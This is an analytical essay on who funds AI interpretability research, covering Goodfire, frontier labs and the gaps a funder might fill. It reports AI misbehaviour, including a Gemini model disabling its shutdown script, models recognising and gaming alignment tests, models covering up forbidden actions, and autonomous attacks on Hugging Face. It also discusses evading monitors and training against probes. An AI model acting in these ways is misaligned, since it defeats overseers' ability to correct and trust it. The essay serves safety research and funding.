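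These shares and durations are guesses. Research here includes researchers' pay and the computing for their experiments. The computing could be expensive, since Goodfire has written about recording activations from a trillion-parameter model. The calculation leaves out revenue and anything left over from earlier rounds, both of which would raise the result. It also assumes that Goodfire spends the money evenly, although startups usually spend more each year as they hire. Goodfire's rounds have come only eight and ten months apart, so it may be willing to spend quickly.

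The number of employees gives a separate check. If each of the 40 people costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is plausible for AI specialists in San Francisco, staff cost $20 million a year. Another $10 million for computing would bring annual spending to $30 million. If half of that goes to research, Goodfire was probably spending about $15 million a year on it in mid-2026, which is near the low estimate, with room to grow towards the middle one. TrueUp's employee count may be out of date, and a few very highly paid researchers would raise the total.

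Under the same middle assumptions, the roughly $43 million that the other startups have raised would pay for about $7 million of research a year. The whole group could then spend around $32 million a year on research, with Goodfire accounting for more than three-quarters of it. If Goodfire sold itself or concentrated on biology, the total could change more than if all the other startups failed.

How neglected interpretability looks depends heavily on which figure is used. A $1 million grant equals 0.7 percent of Goodfire's latest round but 4 percent of a $25 million annual research budget. Someone who mistook the valuation for spending would get less than 0.1 percent. Even the $25 million overstates spending on safety research, because it includes work on scientific models and customer-requested features.

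### What the investors are paying for

Investors might expect Goodfire to earn revenue, be worth buying, or make AI safer. None of its three funding announcements discloses revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls Prima Mente, the company behind the Alzheimer's model, one of Goodfire's first customers, but doesn't report what Prima Mente paid.

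Ember's old prices suggest that the self-service business could have earned little. Contrary Research lists a charge of $1.90 per million tokens for the larger of two Llama models and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer running at that limit all year would have used about 26 billion tokens and paid roughly $50,000. At twenty times annual revenue, a generous multiple for most software companies, a $1.25 billion valuation for Goodfire would require about $63 million a year, or 1,250 customers using Ember at the limit all year.

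Ember was actually used mostly by researchers. Contrary Research reported that the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling each month, and attributed this to hundreds of researchers doing basic interpretability work. Goodfire's tools had also supported a hackathon with more than 200 researchers from 15 countries. Besides Rakuten, the early partners included Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which both test AI systems for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. These users may have found Ember valuable, but they were a small market with limited budgets, and some probably depended on safety grants.

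The investors in the February 2026 round must therefore have expected larger contracts, a new product or a sale of the company. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* already described working closely with frontier model developers. One contract worth several million dollars a year would bring in more revenue than dozens of Ember customers at the limit, and the agreement with OpenAI could become such a contract.

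Investors could profit from a sale of Goodfire even if it never found many customers, because only one or two frontier labs need to want the company. At $5 billion, those who invested in February 2026 would have quadrupled their money in less than a year, and those who invested in April 2025 would have made around twenty times theirs. Investors can therefore be right about a startup's price while its tools remain unprofitable. After a sale, the buyer may also keep the researchers and drop the product.

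Some of the people involved also care about safety for its own sake. According to Contrary Research, two of Goodfire's founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, left their previous company in 2023 because they thought reducing AI risk was the most important problem to work on. That December, Ho argued on LessWrong that for-profit safety companies could grow faster than nonprofits by "tapping into a different pool of resources". He also expected startups that worked on short-term safety problems to become well placed to work on long-term ones. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Deng lists reducing catastrophic risks among its aims.

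Ho's plan is close to the argument against further grants, since it relies on customers and investors to pay for work that philanthropists would otherwise have to fund. Goodfire's fundraising is good evidence that this approach can bring in resources, because few safety nonprofits could raise $150 million in a single round. It is weaker evidence that solving customers' problems leads to solutions for long-term risks. Commercial pressure could also lead the company away from its founders' aims, particularly if biology or hallucination tools sell better.

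Several investors had reasons beyond the likely return. Juniper Ventures, which specialises in AI safety startups, invested in the first round and again in 2026. Mythos Ventures, which is also interested in AI safety, joined the first. Eric Schmidt, the former Google CEO, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy behind the survey of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. When Anthropic invested in 2025, Amodei called the field one of "the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, which he presented as part of developing powerful AI responsibly. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from better tools, so its motives were probably mixed. Goodfire didn't name Anthropic among its 2026 investors, although the list ended with "and others".

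An investor who values safety may accept a lower return or a greater chance of losing everything, so their investment is weaker evidence of customer demand. The money might otherwise have gone to other safety work, in which case the safety field as a whole has gained less than the size of the round suggests.

Ordinary investors seem to have supplied most of Goodfire's capital. Lightspeed, Menlo and B Capital led the three rounds, and a lead investor normally negotiates the price and contributes the largest amount. The announcements don't break down the money by investor, so a funder has to guess each one's share. If a fifth of the 2026 round came from investors mainly concerned with safety, $120 million would reflect commercial expectations, and the middle estimate of market-funded research would fall from $25 million to $20 million a year.

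## Find out what frontier labs fund themselves

Frontier labs also employ interpretability researchers directly and can pay them with revenue from other products. Unlike a startup, a lab that wants this work done doesn't have to persuade investors that interpretability will sell. A lab's reasons still matter to a funder because they affect which research the lab pays for and how long it will keep paying.

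### What the labs published from 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and preprints whose first author worked at one of the companies, then assigned each of the 80 papers to the best-fitting research area. They also judged which areas would stay neglected because companies had little incentive to work on them.

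| Research area | Papers | Expected to stay neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | No |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No |
| Power-seeking | 3 | No |
| Honesty | 3 | No |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 2 | Yes |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | No |
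| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Yes |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Yes |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | No |

Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 24 percent of the papers. Its share of the labs' total safety research, including unpublished work, was probably lower, because companies can publish interpretability results with little risk, while publishing robustness work may show attackers what they have to defeat.

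Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues credit the company with 12 of 17 in their discussion of incentives, but their table counts 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version that missed some papers. Anthropic's share of the 19 was between 63 and 74 percent, depending on how many of the other two papers it wrote. A change of priorities at Anthropic could therefore affect the labs' total output more than changes at the other two labs combined.

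They found mixed incentives for this work. Customers would hardly notice progress in interpretability, but it would impress the technical people a lab wants to hire. If a law forbade driverless cars to consider pedestrians' demographics when a crash is unavoidable, a company that understood its models could show that it complied. But the same company might worry that better tools would bring such laws sooner. The gains for a lab's products would be indirect but possibly large.

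Delaney and colleagues left the values of founders and staff out of this analysis because they didn't know how those values would affect the choice between research areas, and thought companies might become more profit-driven as the financial stakes rose. But they also suggest that Anthropic's large output might come from its particular values and history, in which case the analysis leaves out the main reason for most of the papers.

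Some of their forecasts have proved more accurate than others. They found no papers on controlling misaligned systems but didn't expect the area to stay neglected, and OpenAI now has an elaborate system for monitoring its own models. They expected model organisms to stay neglected, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team now regards them as one of the developments that make its new approach possible.

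In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 posts from its interpretability team, 50 from its alignment team and 39 from the team that stress-tests its models. Interpretability produced 28 percent of the three teams' posts. This newer count is rough and isn't comparable with the earlier 24 percent, because it covers one company, includes posts that aren't papers, and counts everything on the page instead of a fixed period.

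### Google DeepMind looks for quicker results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now chooses problems that it expects to matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. It measures progress with "proxy tasks", experiments on today's models that should indicate whether a method will help with future ones.

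Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work researchers had put into them.

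The 8 percent may be slightly off, because steering can damage a model in other ways. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge it is hard to tell whether a changed answer comes from lower test awareness or from a side effect. But Anthropic learned very little from a score of zero when the model knew it was being tested. The obvious black-box alternative is to write more realistic tests, and the team expects this to get harder as models improve.

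Nanda and colleagues give two main reasons for the change. Models now do things that safety researchers want to explain, such as cheating on tasks and behaving differently when tested, and the ambitious work, including their own, had made disappointing progress. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools complicate the computation further. The team also sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough at the frontier. If the team is right, that is discouraging for Guide Labs.

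Wiblin, introducing an interview with team member Neel Nanda, says Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead." The team is more cautious in its post, where it describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't ask everyone to stop.

The team has reduced its work on reverse-engineering and sparse autoencoders. It now works on problems such as suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, using probes to build monitors that need little compute, and finding out why a model did something alarming. It tries the simplest method first, even if that means ignoring the model's internals.

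In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added a sentence giving the shutdown priority, Gemini complied every time. They stopped there because the black-box method had answered the question.

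Labs' spending on interpretability is hard to count. Nanda and colleagues say their new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. A funder who counted all of their team's salaries would include a good deal of black-box work and still miss people elsewhere in the company who build probes.

Some researchers think the change is a mistake. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict what the most important discoveries will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected results within ten years. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work.

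Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should do research out of curiosity, and say their own team disagrees about how much. But they expect too many people to choose this kind of research anyway, because they enjoy it. That was safer to assume in December 2025, before Anthropic announced a similar change.

### Anthropic turns to present-day failures

Anthropic's interpretability team was expanding in 2024. In January, it wrote in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that growth had given it more capacity, and by April it was advertising jobs in what it called a small but quickly growing field. The team's main aim was still to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact.

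Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities changed substantially over the past year. The team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also started to study how models think at different levels of abstraction, and this work may not require a complete list of components.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch a plan the model never writes down, so one of the cheapest substitutes for interpretability is losing some of its value.

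Another reason is that models have caused trouble. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and models trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. After such an incident, Anthropic wants to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation prompted the behaviour. The team has spent a lot of time on these investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing with the UK's AI Security Institute. The team also wants to predict how Anthropic's training will affect its models' alignment.

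Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved in the same direction for somewhat different reasons. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind emphasise their disappointment with the old programme, while Lindsey at Anthropic emphasises how much the rest of the company now needs the team's help. A team that changed because its methods failed might return to them after a breakthrough, but a team busy with urgent requests may not have time even if the methods improve.

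Anthropic still does basic research. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines connections that make it difficult to read a network's weights like a computer program. Because of superposition, a network can end up with strong connections between unrelated concepts. These "interference weights" are useless or harm the model's performance. If researchers could identify and remove them, the remaining connections might show what the network had learned to do. The researchers trained a one-layer model small enough that they could examine its connections directly.

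In August 2026, during a year when its priorities were changing, Anthropic published a paper explaining a one-layer model. No customer is likely to pay for such work, so the company still funds some research with no immediate use. One paper doesn't show how much of this research it funds, and the work may have begun under the old priorities.

### What OpenAI does in-house

OpenAI has built white-box monitoring into its own operations. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's models when staff use them internally. The system starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits internal traffic for anything the system missed.

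OpenAI's system seems to be an extended version of the cascades at Google and Anthropic, but it is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Google's published probes were meant to detect customers who wanted help with cyberattacks. Model misbehaviour is much closer to the problem that worries safety funders, and OpenAI is already paying to work on it.

OpenAI has also sought outside help. It held talks with Goodfire and later agreed to let Goodfire's researchers work on its models. This suggests its own staff couldn't do everything the company wanted, or couldn't do it quickly enough. A lab can be good at running probes and still lack people who can explain an unfamiliar failure.

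### Interpretability as a selling point

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei writes that nobody can stop AI progress but people can influence the order in which things are built. He wants tools for understanding models to arrive before the models become too powerful. He hopes commercial competition will help, because if Anthropic wins customers in industries that value explanations, its rivals will have to invest in interpretability to win them back.

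Amodei makes this argument to Anthropic's rivals, telling them to invest more if they don't want Anthropic to have the advantage. A company that had found a lucrative market would normally keep quiet about it, so the passage is better evidence for Amodei wanting other labs to do more research than for Anthropic expecting to make much money from explanations.

The market Amodei describes has been slow to appear. Lenders can mostly satisfy the law with ordinary attribution methods, and Anthropic's clearest published saving from white-box methods comes from using probes to detect misuse. That saving could be worth a lot to a company of Anthropic's size, but the probes require much less understanding of a model than he hoped for.

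At an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Amodei said that Anthropic invested early in mechanistic interpretability even though it had no commercial value for the first four years. He offered this as proof that the company takes safety seriously, so he had a reason to emphasize the lack of commercial value. But the claim is plausible, since Anthropic was publishing this research well before anyone was selling interpretability tools.

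Interpretability may also bring in money indirectly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large corporate customers. Those customers might trust the company more because it publishes interpretability research, even if they never read it. Sales figures would not show this benefit, and the company could probably get much of it from other kinds of safety work.

### What Anthropic tells investors

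Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public on Nasdaq. A company going public has to explain its business and risks to investors, so its account should be less promotional than an essay or interview would be.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) opens by describing safety as part of the company's legal structure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure lets directors fund research that never makes money, but it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount on interpretability.

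Outside shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to cut interpretability research. After the offering, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally appoint and remove a majority of the board. One of the seven founders is Chris Olah, whom Amodei calls the founder of mechanistic interpretability, so the field has a strong advocate among the people who control Anthropic. The founders as a group could still decide that other work matters more.

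Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to sound like a normal company. He describes its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

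Interpretability isn't among his ten main takeaways. That is weak evidence, because he chose the points that seemed important to him. But if Anthropic expected to earn a lot by explaining its models' decisions, it would have good reason to make this clear to investors, and a careful reader would probably have noticed.

### How many people and how much money

Lab team sizes are harder to establish than paper counts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has eight authors, which gives a rough idea of the size of Google DeepMind's team, although some team members may not be listed and some of the eight may have other jobs.

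The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people across the whole field worked on pragmatic interpretability. Its page on *Reverse engineering* gives 100 to 200 for the more ambitious kind. The figures include academics and independent researchers. Some people appear in both lists, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Both estimates predate most of the changes at Anthropic.

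A hypothetical team of 30 interpretability researchers, at $1 million each per year in pay and computing, would cost a lab $30 million a year, about the same as the middle estimate for all interpretability startups combined. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the team would cost less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand.

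A company this rich can fund interpretability without ever finding out whether the work is profitable, so a large team is poor evidence that companies fund it because it is profitable. A grant to a frontier lab for this research would also almost certainly add nothing, since the lab could easily provide the same amount itself. Experienced people are harder for the lab to find, and a grant that trains researchers may end up supplying labs with staff.

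### Profit, values or pressure

Lab leaders' statements about their motives are only part of the evidence. It also helps to ask what a lab would do differently under each possible motive.

| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Products or savings depend on the work, and the lab cuts projects that don't pay | Years of spending without revenue, or publishing methods that competitors can use |
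| Founders' values | Spending began before any revenue or serious incident, and survives when money is short | The lab drops the work once it becomes expensive |
| Pressure after incidents | Tasks or budgets change soon after a failure, and staff investigate that failure | The same work was under way earlier and continues when nothing goes wrong |

Values best explain why Anthropic has an interpretability team. The company funded the research for years without revenue, one of its founders had pioneered the field, and it published methods that others could copy. Lindsey acknowledges that incidents have since influenced what the team works on. Profit explains the use of probes in Claude's safeguards better than it explains the long-term research. Anthropic hasn't been short of money, so nobody knows yet whether it would protect that research if it were.

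Google DeepMind's motives are harder to infer. The probes that screen requests to Gemini have an obvious commercial use. But Nanda and colleagues distinguish their programme from "applied interpretability", which takes a present-day use such as misuse monitoring as its goal. They particularly value work that could prove useful within two to five years, in case AGI arrives that soon. These are the researchers' reasons, and Google may have others for paying their salaries, such as keeping talented people or having experts available if a model fails badly. The behaviours the team describes appeared mostly in tests, so there is little sign that a public incident caused the change.

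The evidence of pressure is strongest at OpenAI. Its leaders spoke with Goodfire after AI-caused security breaches over the summer, and it published its monitoring system that autumn. OpenAI may have been using probes before the breaches, in which case the breaches only led it to expand or publicise the work. Pressure is also hard to separate from profit, because a company whose models break into other people's systems will lose customers and attract lawsuits. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risk was an important motive in the founding of all three labs, but that is weak evidence about a budget set many years later.

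A lab's motives for funding interpretability would matter more if circumstances changed, for example if two years passed without a serious incident. A lab that funded it mainly to investigate failures would probably move those researchers to other projects. A lab that used probes to save money would keep the probes but might drop the research behind them. Only a lab whose leaders valued the research for its own sake would have a strong reason to continue, and only while those leaders stayed in charge. We would expect two years without a serious incident if alignment were easy, but the same could happen if alignment were hard and the models had learned to hide their failures.

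## Identify the work that companies leave out

A company funds research when it expects to gain more than the research costs. Benefits to competitors, customers and the public count only if the company can charge for them, so companies pass over some research that would be well worth the cost for society as a whole. *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (Nelson, 1959) made this argument about science, and *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) made it about invention in general.

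Arrow gives three reasons to expect companies to do too little research. Research is risky, a company can keep only part of the value it creates, and a discovery can serve any number of users at no extra cost, so charging for it shuts out people who could have benefited. He expects the shortfall to be largest in basic research, which is useful mainly for further research.

These reasons don't all apply equally to frontier labs. The labs can tolerate the risk, because a large company running many small projects in effect insures itself. Nelson also thought that companies with many different products would do more basic science, since they could find a use for unexpected results, and a lab whose models have many uses fits that description. But a lab that publishes a method helps its competitors, and researchers who change jobs take what they know with them.

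Suppose a lab could run any of three projects, each costing $2 million.

| Project | Value to the lab | Value to everyone, including the lab | Who pays without a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better probe for catching misuse | $5 million | $8 million | The lab |
| A way to test whether a model is hiding its aims | $1 million | $30 million | Nobody |
| Tidier labels for a model's features | $0.5 million | $1 million | Nobody |

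A grant for the probe would add nothing, even though outsiders receive $3 million of the benefit. A grant for the test of hidden aims would produce $30 million of value for $2 million. The feature labels aren't worth their cost to anyone. The gap therefore consists of projects whose value to society is more than their cost, but whose value to any one company is less than their cost. A funder can't find these projects just by looking for research that benefits outsiders, because most research does.

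Companies could sometimes close this gap themselves. If five labs would each gain $1 million from the test for hidden aims, they could split the cost and all come out ahead, but each would gain more if the other four paid.

### Why the gap may widen as alignment gets harder

If alignment is easy, the failures that matter tend to show up as product faults. After an update in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, and users noticed from its behaviour. Chowdhry points out that interpretability didn't detect the problem in advance and that nobody traced it to particular weights or activations. OpenAI still withdrew the update within days because customers were complaining.

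A simple formula shows what changes when failures stay hidden:

*value to the lab of finding a fault = (chance that it would otherwise come to light) × (what it would then cost the lab)*

If a fault would cost the lab $50 million in lost business and has an 80 percent chance of coming to light, finding it first is worth up to $40 million. If a model hides the fault so well that the chance is 1 percent within the period managers plan for, finding it is worth only $500,000 to the lab, even if the fault is far more dangerous to everyone else. Arrow describes a related problem in selling information. Buyers can't know what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. A lab faces much the same problem when deciding whether to pay for a search for hidden deception.

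Shareholders do have a financial reason to prevent a disaster large enough to destroy their lab. If the lab is worth $1 trillion, research that cuts the chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to them, which would pay for a lot of interpretability. But to fund that research, managers have to believe in a danger that nobody has yet seen, and they may think that a competitor will build the dangerous system if they don't. They also have no financial reason to count the harm to everyone else, which could be many times larger than the value of the company.

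Events in 2026 showed that misaligned behaviour can cost companies money before it causes a catastrophe. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's autonomous systems also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since used interpretability to investigate why their models misbehave, although few customers were asking for interpretability before these events.

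The incentive to look for misalignment may therefore be strongest when the problem is moderately difficult, with models doing enough damage to alarm a lab but not hiding the signs well enough to avoid detection. It would weaken again if models became better at hiding. Labs could cause this by accident, because a lab that trains away visible misbehaviour can't easily tell whether it has removed the cause or taught the model to conceal the misbehaviour.

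Safety researchers often name four kinds of work that companies might leave out: independent examination of a lab's models, open tools and replications, long-term work on full understanding, and tests of whether interpretability fails on deceptive models. For each one, a funder has to ask who already pays for it and why other companies don't. A company might expect others to get the benefit, or it might doubt that the research will work.

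### Independent examination of a lab's models

A lab has good reason to look for faults in its own models, but much less reason to let outsiders do so and publish what they find. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally for months before releasing them. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which can't be checked by testing the model alone.

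After details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's November agreements with Goodfire and three other assessors fell far short of that promise. The table draws on descriptions from the announcements, as reproduced by Mowshowitz, and on Transluce's own account.

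| Assessor | What it examines | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Confidential evidence, and some of what employees say |
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Confidential information |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Confidential information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
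| Goodfire | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | Findings that go only to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrow project that covers a handful of models and lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce can read the models' unedited written reasoning and records from earlier training and testing. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to employee-level access, though it expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

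Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six staff would spend four months at OpenAI, looking at training, testing and internal use. By 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If OpenAI keeps to that reading, Apollo may be unable to reach a firm conclusion.

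Conversations with staff are restricted too. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

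OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

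OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles the company proposed in September was time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's tests miss deception, because customers may keep relying on the model until the finding is published.

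Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, despite publicly supporting evaluators' editorial independence. The labs feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors. But someone with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information labs want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For instance, details of how a lab trains a model could help a competitor copy it, but could also show whether the training rewarded deception.

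OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly when a restriction affected their conclusions, which is more disclosure than readers have sometimes had. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that some details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

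Someone already pays for part of this work. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which provides only computing, equipment and a place to work, so someone else must pay the salaries. An examiner who depends on a lab's fees may hesitate to criticise it, which is a strong reason to think there is a gap for funders. But while a grant can pay for examiners, it can't make a lab open its models to them or let them publish.

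Independent examination using interpretability is even rarer, because Goodfire is the only assessor that focuses on model internals, and it reports mainly to OpenAI. The other assessors could use white-box methods where they have the access, but their published plans are mostly about behaviour, written reasoning and training records.

### Open tools and replications

Once a tool exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but a company that gives its tool away may not recover the cost of building it, so companies have a reason to keep their best tools private or charge for them. Arrow noted that a company is likely to profit from basic research only if it can stop others from using the results, and that this restriction slows down everyone who might have built on them.

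Researchers already have some free tools. Chowdhry says Goodfire's paid products compete with software from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and with TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's library for accessing the internals of language models. Transluce also builds open tools. Basic software for examining small and medium-sized models therefore seems reasonably well supplied. Tools for very large models are a more plausible gap, because they are expensive to run and the companies that need them most can build private versions.

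Companies also leave out maintenance, because they have little reason to keep an unprofitable tool running for academics. A researcher whose experiments depend on a commercial product, such as Goodfire's deprecated steering interface, can lose access whenever the seller finds more profitable customers.

Replications are even harder to sell. A company that has announced a success gains little from having it checked and could lose a lot. A competitor that finds an error may prefer to use that knowledge privately. Goodfire's Alzheimer's biomarker is an obvious candidate for independent replication, since other researchers and patients would benefit from learning whether it is reliable.

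Companies do sometimes publish disappointing results. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders presumably saved other teams a lot of wasted effort. Its researchers were free to publish them because Google wasn't trying to sell sparse autoencoders. A startup with a single product would find it harder to publish such results, though its customers would need them more.

### Long-term work on full understanding

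Trying to reverse-engineer whole networks is close to the basic research Arrow had in mind. The results would mostly help other researchers, and nobody knows when they might lead to a product. Anthropic still funds some of this work, although both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned towards more immediate problems.

Arrow also gives a reason to worry when large funders move in the same direction. Early in a field, nobody knows much about which approaches will succeed, so he thought it important to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as evidence came in. If the labs now favour quick results, a grant for slower work keeps an alternative available.

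But this argument depends on how early the research is, and disappointing progress was part of the reason Google DeepMind's team changed course. A company that abandons research because it doesn't expect it to work may be right, in which case a funder who steps in would be funding a failure. To find out whether the work is worth funding, a funder could ask the researchers whether they would continue if their company could keep every dollar of the benefits. If they would, the company is probably leaving out something valuable. Otherwise, the case for a grant has to rest on evidence that the researchers are wrong about the science.

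Some researchers also work on this already, and some would do it for lower pay because they find it interesting, so the gap here is uncertain. The case for a gap looks strongest for projects that need a lot of computing, because even enthusiastic researchers need funding for that.

### Tests of whether the tools fail on deceptive models

Chowdhry reports Nanda's observation that researchers lack a "ground truth" for the concepts a model uses. When a tool labels a feature as "deception", they have no known correct answer to check the label against. This matters less for a product like Rakuten's privacy filter, because people can read a message and see whether it contains a phone number, whereas a deceptive model may conceal the correct answer.

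Researchers can partly get around this by creating the deception themselves.

1. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden aim and to deny having it.
2. A second team, which doesn't know the aim, examines the model with interpretability tools. A third tries to find the aim with black-box methods alone.
3. The first team compares their answers with the truth, and counts how often each team accuses an ordinary model of hiding something.
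4. It then trains the model to evade the tools that worked and repeats the test.

Measuring false accusations is important because a detector that flags every model would pass the other steps. The comparison with black-box methods shows whether the expensive tools added anything.

Labs have reasons to do some of this work. OpenAI already tests its internal monitors with simulated attacks, and Mowshowitz quotes its plans for a second exercise in which METR looks for weaknesses in them. Apollo is also assessing whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls. These tests cover whole monitoring systems, so they may provide little evidence about whether the interpretability component would work by itself.

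Public tests that compare several companies' tools on the same deceptive models would be more useful to everyone else than to the companies themselves. A lab gains from knowing that its detector fails, but publishing the failure could worry customers and help attackers. A company that sells detectors has even less reason to publish. This seems to be the clearest of the four gaps, because the work is feasible on open models and companies have commercial reasons not to publish it.

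A serious limitation of the tests is that a model researchers train to lie about one thing may hide it more crudely than a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training. Failing the tests is therefore good evidence against relying on a tool, but passing them is weaker evidence for it. Step 4 helps by making the deception harder to find.

### Training models on interpretability signals

Some commercial interpretability work could make the safety problem worse. Critics of Goodfire object to its use of internal signals in training, which Mowshowitz has called "The Most Forbidden Technique". Suppose a probe detects deception, and training lowers the model's reward whenever the probe gives a high score. The model can increase its reward either by deceiving less or by deceiving just as much but representing the deception in a way the probe misses. Training will favour whichever change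 is easier, and in the second case the developer ends up with a deceptive model and a probe that no longer detects its deception.

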